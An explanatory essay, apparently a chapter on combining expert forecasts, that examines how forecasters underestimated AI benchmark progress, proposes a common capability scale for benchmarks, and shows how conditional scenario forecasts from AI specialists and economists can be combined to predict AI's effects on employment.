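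For the end of 2026, the three groups' median forecasts were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. People who answered after that date could see evidence that earlier respondents lacked. This is the timing problem described in the section on item response models, even though the survey looks as if everyone answered at once. The organiser can deal with it by comparing answers from before and after the news.

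### The record so far

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared those outcomes with the forecasts. Four of the 38 questions were about AI progress. Three of these were about scores on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

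| What happened | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold level in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by much more, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The two groups therefore did not underestimate change in every field, so a correction for AI forecasts has to be estimated from AI questions.

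In the same check, taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, a large gain. But there was no good evidence that the median beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and individual forecasters did worse than that rule. This is partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, where such a rule is hard to beat.

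More recently, Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The forecasts were his own and those of researchers, superforecasters, the public and company leaders. Todd was a member of the expert panel. In the next table, the first forecast comes from Murphy and colleagues and everything else from Todd. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming benchmark.

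| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
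| Solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecast of 23% on the programming benchmark was well above the average in every group, but less than half of what models had already scored a year before the target date. He also forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major unsolved mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He found that company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Someone who stretched the leaders' six-month predictions to between six and 18 months would have done well.

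Scoring long-range forecasts early favors people who gave high probabilities, because a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can be settled in 2026 only if the answer is yes. Suppose experts correctly give ten milestones a 50% chance each by 2040, and three of them happen in the first two years. Scored on those three alone, the experts look too pessimistic, and anyone who said 90% looks more accurate. This bias most affects the first and last rows of the table. The other three forecasts were for the end of 2026, so little time remained for them to look better, and models or companies had already passed all three. The five rows are also not independent tests, since a single speed-up in AI progress could explain most of them.

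Even so, the errors are too large and too consistent for this to explain them. The tournament and the panel took place three years apart, with different people and different questions, yet their forecasts erred in the same direction.

### An error that everyone shares

It helps to split a forecast of a quantity into three parts:

expert's forecast = truth + shared error + own error

A pool gives each expert a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Its error is therefore

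shared error + weighted average of the experts' own errors

Suppose the experts share an error of −20 points on a benchmark question, and their own errors have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 277 equally weighted experts, the average of their own errors has a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, so the pooled forecast looks extremely precise but is about 20 points too low. Changing the weights would not remove the shared error, and neither would taking the median, which falls by 20 points when every forecast does.

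Weighting experts by agreement can't detect a shared error, because the error cancels out when the organiser compares one expert with the others. It would also reduce the weight of anyone who had avoided the error, like the lone expert in an earlier example.

Weighting experts by past performance helps only if their record comes from the right field. In the tournament, specialists gave the AI outcomes two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did. Weighting people by their success in earlier geopolitical tournaments would have favoured the superforecasters and moved the AI pool in the wrong direction. Reweighting professions would also help little, since Murphy and colleagues found only small differences, rarely statistically significant, between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers.

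Extremizing increases the error when forecasters give a low probability to something that then happens. Multiplying the log odds by 1.5 would have lowered the specialists' forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad from 8.6% to 2.8%, and the superforecasters' from 2.3% to about 0.4%.

The cause seems to be that people read the same evidence in the same way. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also thought too much in percentage points. On a scale suited to steady progress, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees the first rise and later expects a score to go from 10% to only 12% is predicting a sharp slowdown. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his later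 forecasts were more accurate.

### Correcting it

The most direct way to correct an error that experts share is to compare their past forecasts with outcomes. The hidden-states model for inflation forecasts had an intercept that could absorb such an error, and an organiser can estimate a similar correction for AI forecasts. Suppose a panel's past forecasts of benchmark scores were too low by 0.5, 1.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 0 in log odds. Adding the average error, 1.0, to a new pooled forecast of 40% would raise it to 64%. If the organiser only half trusts the record and adds 0.5 instead, the forecast becomes 52%.

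A halfway correction may be too large. Benchmark scores from the same year tend to rise together, so five of them contain less information than five independent tests would. If forecasters have already learned from their mistakes, a correction based on their old forecasts will overshoot. The eighth wave suggests that some have, since superforecasters, who had predicted the slowest progress in the tournament, now expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did.

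Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a detailed scenario of very rapid progress that they had helped to write. On quantitative measures, they put actual progress during 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. The result depends partly on how they pooled the predictions. Grouping them by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures. An organiser who had replaced the slow forecasts with this scenario would have been too early on many measures, but too low on revenue. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

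The other remedy is a reference forecast that doesn't come from the experts. Trend extrapolation did about as well as the tournament's pooled forecast and takes almost no effort. Showing the panel the trend and asking each expert for reasons to depart from it would at least make a shared assumption visible. But the extrapolation has to use a suitable scale, for the reason Todd gives.

### A common scale for AI benchmarks

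*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, provides such a scale by applying an item response model to AI models themselves. The table has one row per AI model and one column per benchmark. It's sparse, because old models never took new tests and nobody bothers to run new models on tests that have become too easy. The idea is the same as in the two-parameter model described earlier:

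expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The only real change from a school exam is that the score is the share of problems solved instead of whether a single answer is right or wrong.

An invented example with a slope of 1 shows how the scale connects models that have no benchmark in common.

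| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 73% | – | 1 |
| Middle model | 95% | 27% | 3 |
| New model | – | 73% | 5 |

The old model scored 73% on the easy benchmark, and the new model scored 73% on the hard one. The middle model took both, so it links the other two as Cleo linked Ana and Ben. In log odds, it beat the old model by 2 on the easy benchmark and trailed the new model by 2 on the hard one, so the new model is ahead of the old one by 4. Only differences are meaningful, so the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0 in this example, which puts the hard one's at 4.

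Steady progress appears as equal steps on the capability scale, but not in benchmark scores. Capability rises by 2 from each model to the next. On the hard benchmark, the three models score 5%, 27% and 73%, and a fourth model with the same increase in capability would score 95%, so the gains are 22, 46 and 22 points. Extending the first gain in a straight line would predict a score of 49% for the third model, far below its 73%. Todd describes a similar mistake.

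Forecasters can use capability on the common scale as a target. A single benchmark is a poor target for long-range forecasts because scores cannot exceed 100%. Once scores on FrontierMath reached 94%, forecasting the 2030 score became much less useful. The common scale has no upper limit, and researchers can add new benchmarks as scores on old ones approach 100%, as long as some models are tested on both old and new.

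A common capability scale could also let an organiser pool forecasts from experts who had no questions in common. Suppose one expert forecasts that next year's best model will score 95% on the easy benchmark, and another forecasts that it will score 73% on the hard one. The organiser can't compare these scores directly. On the common scale, the first expert expects a capability of 3 and the second expects 5, which is a large disagreement. Their mean is 4, which corresponds to 98% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one.

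The conversion becomes unreliable near a benchmark's maximum score. On the easy benchmark, 99% implies a capability of 4.6 and 99.5% implies 5.3, but few people could say whether their forecast was 99% or 99.5%. Missing scores in the table of models can also cause bias if developers tend to publish favorable results. The method assumes a single underlying capability, so an AI system that is strong in mathematics and weak at office work gets one number that describes neither skill well. A forecasting question would need to specify the version of the scale in advance, since every new result can shift the estimates for older models.

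### What the surveys could add

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned questions to experts and took a plain mean of their distributions, while the panel reports a median. Neither headline result uses performance weights or extremizing. Leaving out extremizing was sensible given the experts' shared error.

Linking questions would help the panel most, because its topics change from wave to wave. If every wave repeated, say, three questions about capability, the organiser could see whether a change in the median came from new evidence or different people answering. The simplest check is to follow the experts who answered in both waves, as in the surveys of economists.

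The repeated questions would also help to estimate absent experts' answers. Suppose the 18% who missed a wave had answered earlier questions one standard deviation above the average, and answers to old and new questions have a correlation of 0.6. Their missing answers should then be about 0.6 standard deviations above the average of the rest, which would raise the panel's mean by 0.18 × 0.6, or about 0.11 standard deviations. This small adjustment suggests that absences aren't the panel's main problem.

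A linking task, which every expert answers, would add little to the survey by Grace and colleagues, because random assignment already gave the tasks respondents in common and each task had 250 estimates. It would be more useful in a panel of 40, where randomly assigning each person four of 39 tasks would leave about four estimates per task. If everyone instead answered three common tasks plus one or two assigned at random, the organiser could see who is generally optimistic and adjust for some tasks having more optimists than others by chance.

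The panel can also start to measure its members' accuracy, because its short-range questions are beginning to resolve. If each member has ten resolved questions, the shrinkage formula gives a trust of 18% to 59%, using the lowest and highest values of k from the section on performance weights. The true figure is probably lower, because one surprise in AI progress can decide several questions at once. A member who happened to expect the faster trend would then score very well on all of them.

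Accuracy on short-range questions may not carry over to distant ones. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so weighting by accuracy would have barely changed those pooled estimates. The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

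## Forecasts of AI's effects on work

A forecast of unemployment in 2030 depends on how capable AI will be by then and on how AI that capable would affect employment. Few people know much about both. A machine learning researcher may have well-founded views about AI progress but only a layperson's views about hiring, and for a labour economist it is usually the other way round.

Conditional forecasts let each of them answer only the part they know. A conditional forecast assumes that a stated scenario comes true. If exactly one of three scenarios must come true, the ordinary, unconditional forecast is

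P(slow) × forecast if slow + P(moderate) × forecast if moderate + P(rapid) × forecast if rapid

Suppose Ana gives slow, moderate and rapid AI progress probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. Ben has no idea how likely each scenario is, but he expects unemployment of 4% if progress is slow, 5% if it is moderate and 8% if it is rapid. Weighting Ben's figures by Ana's probabilities gives a forecast of 1.2% + 2.5% + 1.6% = 5.3%. Ana and Ben still have no questions in common, but the organiser can combine their answers without knowing which of them is the better forecaster.

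### A survey built on scenarios

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected such forecasts from economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the US public between October 2025 and February 2026.

The three scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and it outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents. The instructions warned that regulation or social norms could delay the use of such systems, so forecasters also had to predict adoption.

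The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished the survey. After removing those who didn't meet their criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers. They also had 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, which probably explains much of the low response rate, although the researchers paid experts $100 an hour.

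Because only 3% answered, the bounds described earlier for missing answers are almost useless. The participating economists were younger, more European and less cited than those invited, and only two of the 69 came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. The researchers reweighted the economists by experience and continent, which made the forecasts of labour force participation noticeably more extreme. Even so, economists willing to spend a whole day on questions about AI may well expect more from it than their colleagues do. The researchers did not reweight the public's forecasts, and the other groups were too small to reweight.

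### What the economists expect

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%, for a combined 61.4% on moderate or rapid progress. Superforecasters thought slow progress more likely, giving it 45.0% and rapid progress 12.6%. The public gave rapid progress 18.1%.

The main measure of work was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025. The median economist expected it to be 61.0% at the start of 2030 and 58.3% in 2050, or 55.0% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid.

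Economists expected unemployment to change much less, reaching 5% in 2050 overall and 6% in the rapid scenario. Participation can fall without a similar rise in unemployment because people who give up looking for work leave the labour force and no longer count as unemployed. With 55% of adults participating and 6% of those unemployed, about 52% of adults would have jobs, compared with 60% in early 2025, and most of that decline would come from lower participation.

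Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid scenario. They subtract the rapid forecast for 2050 from the slow one, 59.2%, and multiply the gap of 4.2 percentage points by the current adult population of about 270 million. They thus treat the slow scenario as a world without further effects from AI. They concede that worlds with rapid AI progress may differ from slow ones for other reasons, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

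The survey randomly assigned each person about 10 of 43 groups of occupations to rank by expected job growth, which left more than three quarters of the possible answers blank. Economists expected growth in personal care, health and the military, and losses among clerks and machine operators. Assuming rapid AI progress didn't change their answers by a statistically detectable amount. But with 69 economists, each group of occupations got only about 16 answers, so the share predicting growth has a standard error of up to 12 or 13 percentage points, and the survey could have missed a sizeable effect.

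### AI specialists' probabilities, economists' forecasts

An organiser can take the scenario probabilities from the survey's AI experts (the company staff and policy researchers together) and the conditional forecasts from its economists. The AI experts disagreed a good deal, with the middle half of their answers running from 16.5% to 60% for slow progress, 30% to 60% for moderate and 5% to 20% for rapid. It's therefore worth doing the calculation twice, with two sets of probabilities within those ranges. A cautious AI expert might give the three scenarios 60%, 35% and 5%, and a bold one 20%, 60% and 20%.

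| Economists' median forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Sum, cautious AI expert | Sum, bold AI expert | Economists' direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.1% (assumed) | 55.0% | 58.3% | 57.1% | 58.3% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.4% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output, 2050 | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 51.0% | 49.4% | 50.0% |
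| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.5% | 14.2% | 10.1% |

The moderate figure for participation is the midpoint of the other two. The first row for the bold AI expert is 0.2 × 59.2% + 0.6 × 57.1% + 0.2 × 55.0% = 57.1%.

Replacing a cautious AI expert with a bold one lowers expected participation by only 1.2 points. The combined forecasts range from 57.1% to 58.3%, close to the direct answers of economists (58.3%) and superforecasters (58.2%) but below the 60.0% given by both the AI experts and the public.

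AI experts expected more people to be working than economists did overall, but not in the rapid scenario, where their median was 54.0%. Their overall forecast can be as high as 60% only if they expected roughly 60% to 61% in the other scenarios, whereas economists expected 59.2% even with slow progress. So the two groups seem to disagree partly about things other than AI, such as how an ageing population affects participation. Economists should know more about that, though the AI experts' overall forecast is closer to the 62.1% that the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, expects for the late 2040s.

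Scenario probabilities matter far more for extreme outcomes than for central forecasts. In the rapid scenario, the economists' pooled distribution gives about one chance in seven that participation will be below 45% in 2050. The scenario therefore adds 2.9 percentage points to the overall chance of that outcome if a bold AI expert gives it a 20% probability, but only 0.7 points if a cautious one gives it 5%. A government preparing for mass job losses has much more reason to care which AI expert is right than one that needs only a central forecast.

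### When the parts can be added

Both groups have to mean the same thing by each scenario. Ana might call progress rapid when AI beats people at most office work, while Ben assumes that robots can also work in any home or factory. Multiplying her 20% by his forecast would then apply her probability to a much bigger change than she had in mind. This could happen in this survey because its scenarios combine office work with robotics. Karger and colleagues found that people who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. That consistency is reassuring, but the two groups' forecasts could still be mismatched if economists and AI experts departed from the descriptions to different degrees.

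The organiser should also combine means. Multiplying the AI experts' mean probabilities by the economists' mean forecasts gives the same result as pairing every AI expert with every economist, doing the sum for each pair and averaging all the results. Medians have no such property. In this example, slow and rapid progress are equally likely:

| | Participation if slow | Participation if rapid | Overall |
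|---|---|---|---|
| Economist 1 | 62% | 50% | 56% |
| Economist 2 | 62% | 58% | 60% |
| Economist 3 | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Mean | 60.7% | 55.3% | 58% |
| Median | 62% | 58% | 58% |

Combining the two conditional means gives 58%, the same as the mean overall forecast. Combining the conditional medians gives 60%, but the median overall forecast is 58%.

The economists' published forecasts are medians, so the sums above are approximations. With the economists' own mean probabilities, the sum matches their direct answer for GDP growth (2.5%) and almost matches it for workers' share of output (50.1% against 50.0%). The sum is higher than the direct answer for unemployment in 2050 (5.6% against 5.0%) and for AI-assisted work hours in 2030 (12.6% against 10.1%). Round numbers may explain part of the unemployment gap. The close matches are less impressive than they look, because the researchers checked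 each person's answers for consistency and asked people to reconsider inconsistent ones.

Even means can be inconsistent with each other within one group if its members give different probabilities. Suppose two economists both expect 60% participation without rapid progress. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 58% participation if it happens, while the other gives it a 30% chance and expects 52%. Their overall forecasts are 59.8% and 57.6%, with a mean of 58.7%. Weighting their mean forecasts for each scenario by their mean probabilities gives 59.0% instead, because it ignores that the economist who thinks rapid progress is more likely also expects it to reduce participation more. Whether to keep that link depends on why it exists. If the second economist understands AI better, the link is useful information. If he is just pessimistic about everything, the organiser is better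 off without it.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Splitting the question in two can also show where experts disagree. In a 2025 essay, Cunningham argued that forecasters differ mainly about how fast AI will improve and largely agree on the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this claim by extending the previous section's breakdown of the variance in pooled forecasts to include differences between scenarios as well as between forecasters.

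For participation in 2050, economists' disagreement about what happens within a scenario accounted for 39.7% of the variance, and their disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities accounted for 0.2%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. For GDP growth in 2030, the two kinds of disagreement accounted for 16.1% and 0.3%.

A rough calculation shows why the probabilities matter so little. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Raising the probability from 6.7% to 20% lowers expected participation in 2050 by about 0.4 points, because the forecast for the rapid scenario is only about 3 points below the average of the other two. Within a scenario, by contrast, the economists' expectations had a standard deviation of about 4.2 points.

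The calculation treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, because economists gave ranges only for their overall and rapid forecasts. It therefore counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. This can't be much, because participation changes by about 0.9 points when the probability of slow progress rises from the economists' lower quartile to their upper quartile and the probability of moderate progress falls by the same amount.

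The long horizon is a bigger problem because the scenarios end in 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until then may imagine very different AI in 2050, and the method attributes the resulting difference in their job forecasts to economics. For participation in 2030, which the scenarios do cover, disagreement about effects made up a smaller share of the variance, 11.6%, but still far more than the 0.2% from disagreement about AI progress.

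### Anthropic's survey

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They work with Anthropic, the AI company, and compared its staff with US adults. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 39% of US adults did. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

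Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. This suggests that the two groups have similar ideas about how AI affects jobs but very different expectations of AI itself.

A Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the samples. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel. The researchers weighted these answers to match the US population but didn't weight those of the 1,334 staff. The public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did so, depending on the question. The analysis excluded those answers, so the public results cover only people who gave an opinion. Staff couldn't answer "don't know" but could skip questions.

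| | Karger and colleagues | Sacher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | Economists with one another | Anthropic staff with US adults |
| Dates | October 2025 to February 2026 | August 2026 |
| Question about AI | Probabilities of three scenarios | What AI will be able to do, including one's own work |
| Question about jobs | Forecasts for each scenario | Expected unemployment |
| Evidence about the economics | Spread of forecasts within a scenario | Link between one's own job and unemployment |

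These findings are compatible because two groups can differ greatly in their average view of AI while the members of each disagree about its effects. An equally strong link in both groups doesn't show that people agree. If expected unemployment in both groups rises by one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the share of work that people expect AI to do, two people who each expect AI to do half of their work could still forecast unemployment of 5% and 15%. The link is the slope of the line relating these two expectations, whereas the economists' survey measured how far individual forecasts fall from that line.

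The link isn't a conditional forecast either, because a gloomy person may expect both to lose her work to AI and to see high unemployment without believing that one causes the other. An experiment would be a better test. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* surveyed 2,440 US adults, and those who read about rapid advances in AI predicted that automation would come somewhat sooner. Their economic outlook hardly changed, though concern about unemployment rose modestly when the researchers combined the different timelines. Because the reading changed expectations about AI only a little, a large effect on the outlook was unlikely.

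Differences in occupation may also explain some of the gap in expectations. Employed US adults expected AI to be able to do an average of 28% of their work by 2030, while staff expected 75%. A nurse and a programmer who agree about AI would still give different answers about their own jobs.

The economists' survey has the opposite weakness, since it included few people with expectations like those of Anthropic's staff. Suppose one person gives rapid progress a probability of 80%, another gives it the economists' 14%, and both accept the economists' conditional forecasts. Their forecasts of GDP growth up to 2030 would differ by about 0.6 points, as much as economists typically disagree within a scenario. Their forecasts of participation in 2050 would differ by about 2 points, only half of the economists' typical disagreement. Disagreement about AI progress would therefore matter more in a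 panel with many AI optimists, especially for growth.

The growth figures from Anthropic's survey are another reason to think the economics is in dispute. The researchers used the company's economic model to calculate the GDP growth in 2030 that each person's answers implied. According to PyTorchKR, the median was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for US adults, and beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly, the median forecast for average growth up to 2030 was 2.4%. The samples and periods differ, but probably not by enough to explain why the implied figure for US adults is more than double the direct forecast.

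Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* uses a model that treats the economy as a set of tasks, and this model in effect replaces the economists in the calculation. In the model, unemployment stays within its historical range when growth is up to about twice its normal rate, and knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only when growth is faster than any in history. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of only 3.3% up to 2030, even with rapid AI progress. Someone who accepts Anthropic staff's view of AI must still choose between the model and the economists, and that choice greatly changes the forecast.

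Anthropic has a stake in these findings because it sells the technology and, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, had filed for a public share offering by late October. The idea that people closest to AI expect the most from it, and that others differ mainly because they have seen less, suits a company looking for customers and investors. That isn't a reason to dismiss the survey, and a repeat in September with 7,613 US adults gave similar results, though the share expecting Nobel-level discoveries rose from 39% to 44%. But staff may be optimistic because of what they have seen, where they chose to work, or what they hope to earn, and a survey can't separate these reasons.

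### Why these forecasts are hard to score

Most of the disagreement could continue for decades, because the outcomes arrive slowly. In addition, only one scenario will come true, so nobody can ever score the conditional forecasts for the others. By the economists' own estimate, there is an 86% chance that nobody will ever be able to check their forecasts for rapid progress.

Outcomes are also noisy. Economists' median forecasts for labor force participation in 2030 were 61.5% with slow AI progress and 59.3% with rapid progress. That gap of 2.2 points is smaller than the 3.2-point fall in participation over two months of the pandemic. The standard deviation of the economists' pooled forecast for 2030 is about 4 points. If that is a fair measure of the uncertainty in each scenario, and outcomes follow a bell curve, a result of exactly 59.3% would be only about 1.2 times as likely with rapid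 progress as with slow. That result would therefore provide almost no evidence about which economists had understood AI's effects.

Researchers disagree about the cause even when employment clearly changes. Karger and colleagues describe a US study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar decline, but the decline wasn't linked to whether firms had adopted AI. Researchers at Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, though they found signs that hiring of young people in exposed occupations had slowed.

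The same research gives reasons to be cautious about such forecasts. A prominent earlier attempt to identify jobs that could move abroad classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later. US government forecasts of growth by occupation got the direction right but added little to a straight-line extrapolation of past trends.

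One recent short-range forecast was too high. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents to the consultancy's 2025 survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount. A year later, 14% reported that it had. The respondents may have differed between the two surveys, which could explain some of the gap. The share expecting reductions in the following year nevertheless rose to 39%.

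The forecasts of AI capability in the previous section, by contrast, were mostly too low, so an organiser who corrected for this by raising every AI-related forecast could make the job forecasts worse. Conditional forecasts avoid this problem because she can use the record on capability to correct the probability of each scenario without changing the economists' forecasts of what would happen in it. For example, adding 1 to the log odds of rapid progress raises the economists' probability from 14% to 31%. If the probabilities of the other two scenarios fall in proportion, expected participation in 2050 falls by about half a percentage point.

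### Indicators for the next year or two

In the meantime, an organiser could test the experts with seed questions about near-term labour statistics. The best statistics to use are those that AI should affect before it affects total employment.

| Seed question | What the answer would not show |
|---|---|
| What share of work hours will generative AI assist? | Whether it replaces workers or makes them more productive |
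| How far will employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations lag behind that in other occupations? | Whether AI caused the gap, or whether those affected found other jobs |
| What share of companies will report job cuts due to AI? | How many jobs they cut, or how many other companies created |
| What share of technical hires at AI companies will be junior? | Whether companies elsewhere will follow |
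| How fast will output per hour grow? | How much of the growth comes from AI |

The share of work hours assisted by AI separates the scenarios best. Economists forecast that it will rise from an estimated 3.35% in 2024 to 8.0% in 2030 if AI progress is slow, or 24.2% if it is rapid. That threefold difference should stand out from the noise, but a difference of 2 percentage points in labor force participation won't. A survey of AI users that Anthropic (2026) launched in April could provide more frequent data on how people think AI is changing their work. However, its respondents may not resemble the workforce, and a company that sells AI shouldn't be the only judge of how widely people use it.

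Comparing occupations exposed to AI with other occupations removes much of the effect of recessions and pandemics, which hit both groups. It doesn't remove the effect of shocks that mainly hit exposed occupations, such as a slump in software investment. Organisers would also have to fix the list of exposed occupations in advance, because choosing it afterwards could change the result.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company, which uses AI heavily, could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. They report that junior positions have made up a smaller share of its technical hiring as its use of AI agents has grown. By August 2026, its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. But Anthropic is one company and builds the tools it uses, and the junior share of its hiring could also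 have fallen because its needs changed as it grew.

National figures may lag well behind advances in AI. 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, a Chinese report on a discussion at Harvard in September 2026, said that US unemployment was steady at 4.1% and that productivity had not clearly surged despite rapid gains in AI. Anthropic's chief economist explained that companies must reorganise and invest before they see the benefits. If so, an economist who forecasts no change could score well for several years and then be badly wrong.

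The organiser could also ask conditional questions that resolve within a year. She could ask economists how many companies will report AI-related job cuts if the length of task that AI can complete doubles by December, and how many if it doesn't. Each year, she could score the answer whose condition came true, which would test the economists' forecasts of AI's effects separately from forecasts of AI progress. But the scores would come from a period in which AI assists perhaps a tenth of work hours, far below the 62% that economists expect by 2050 in the rapid scenario.
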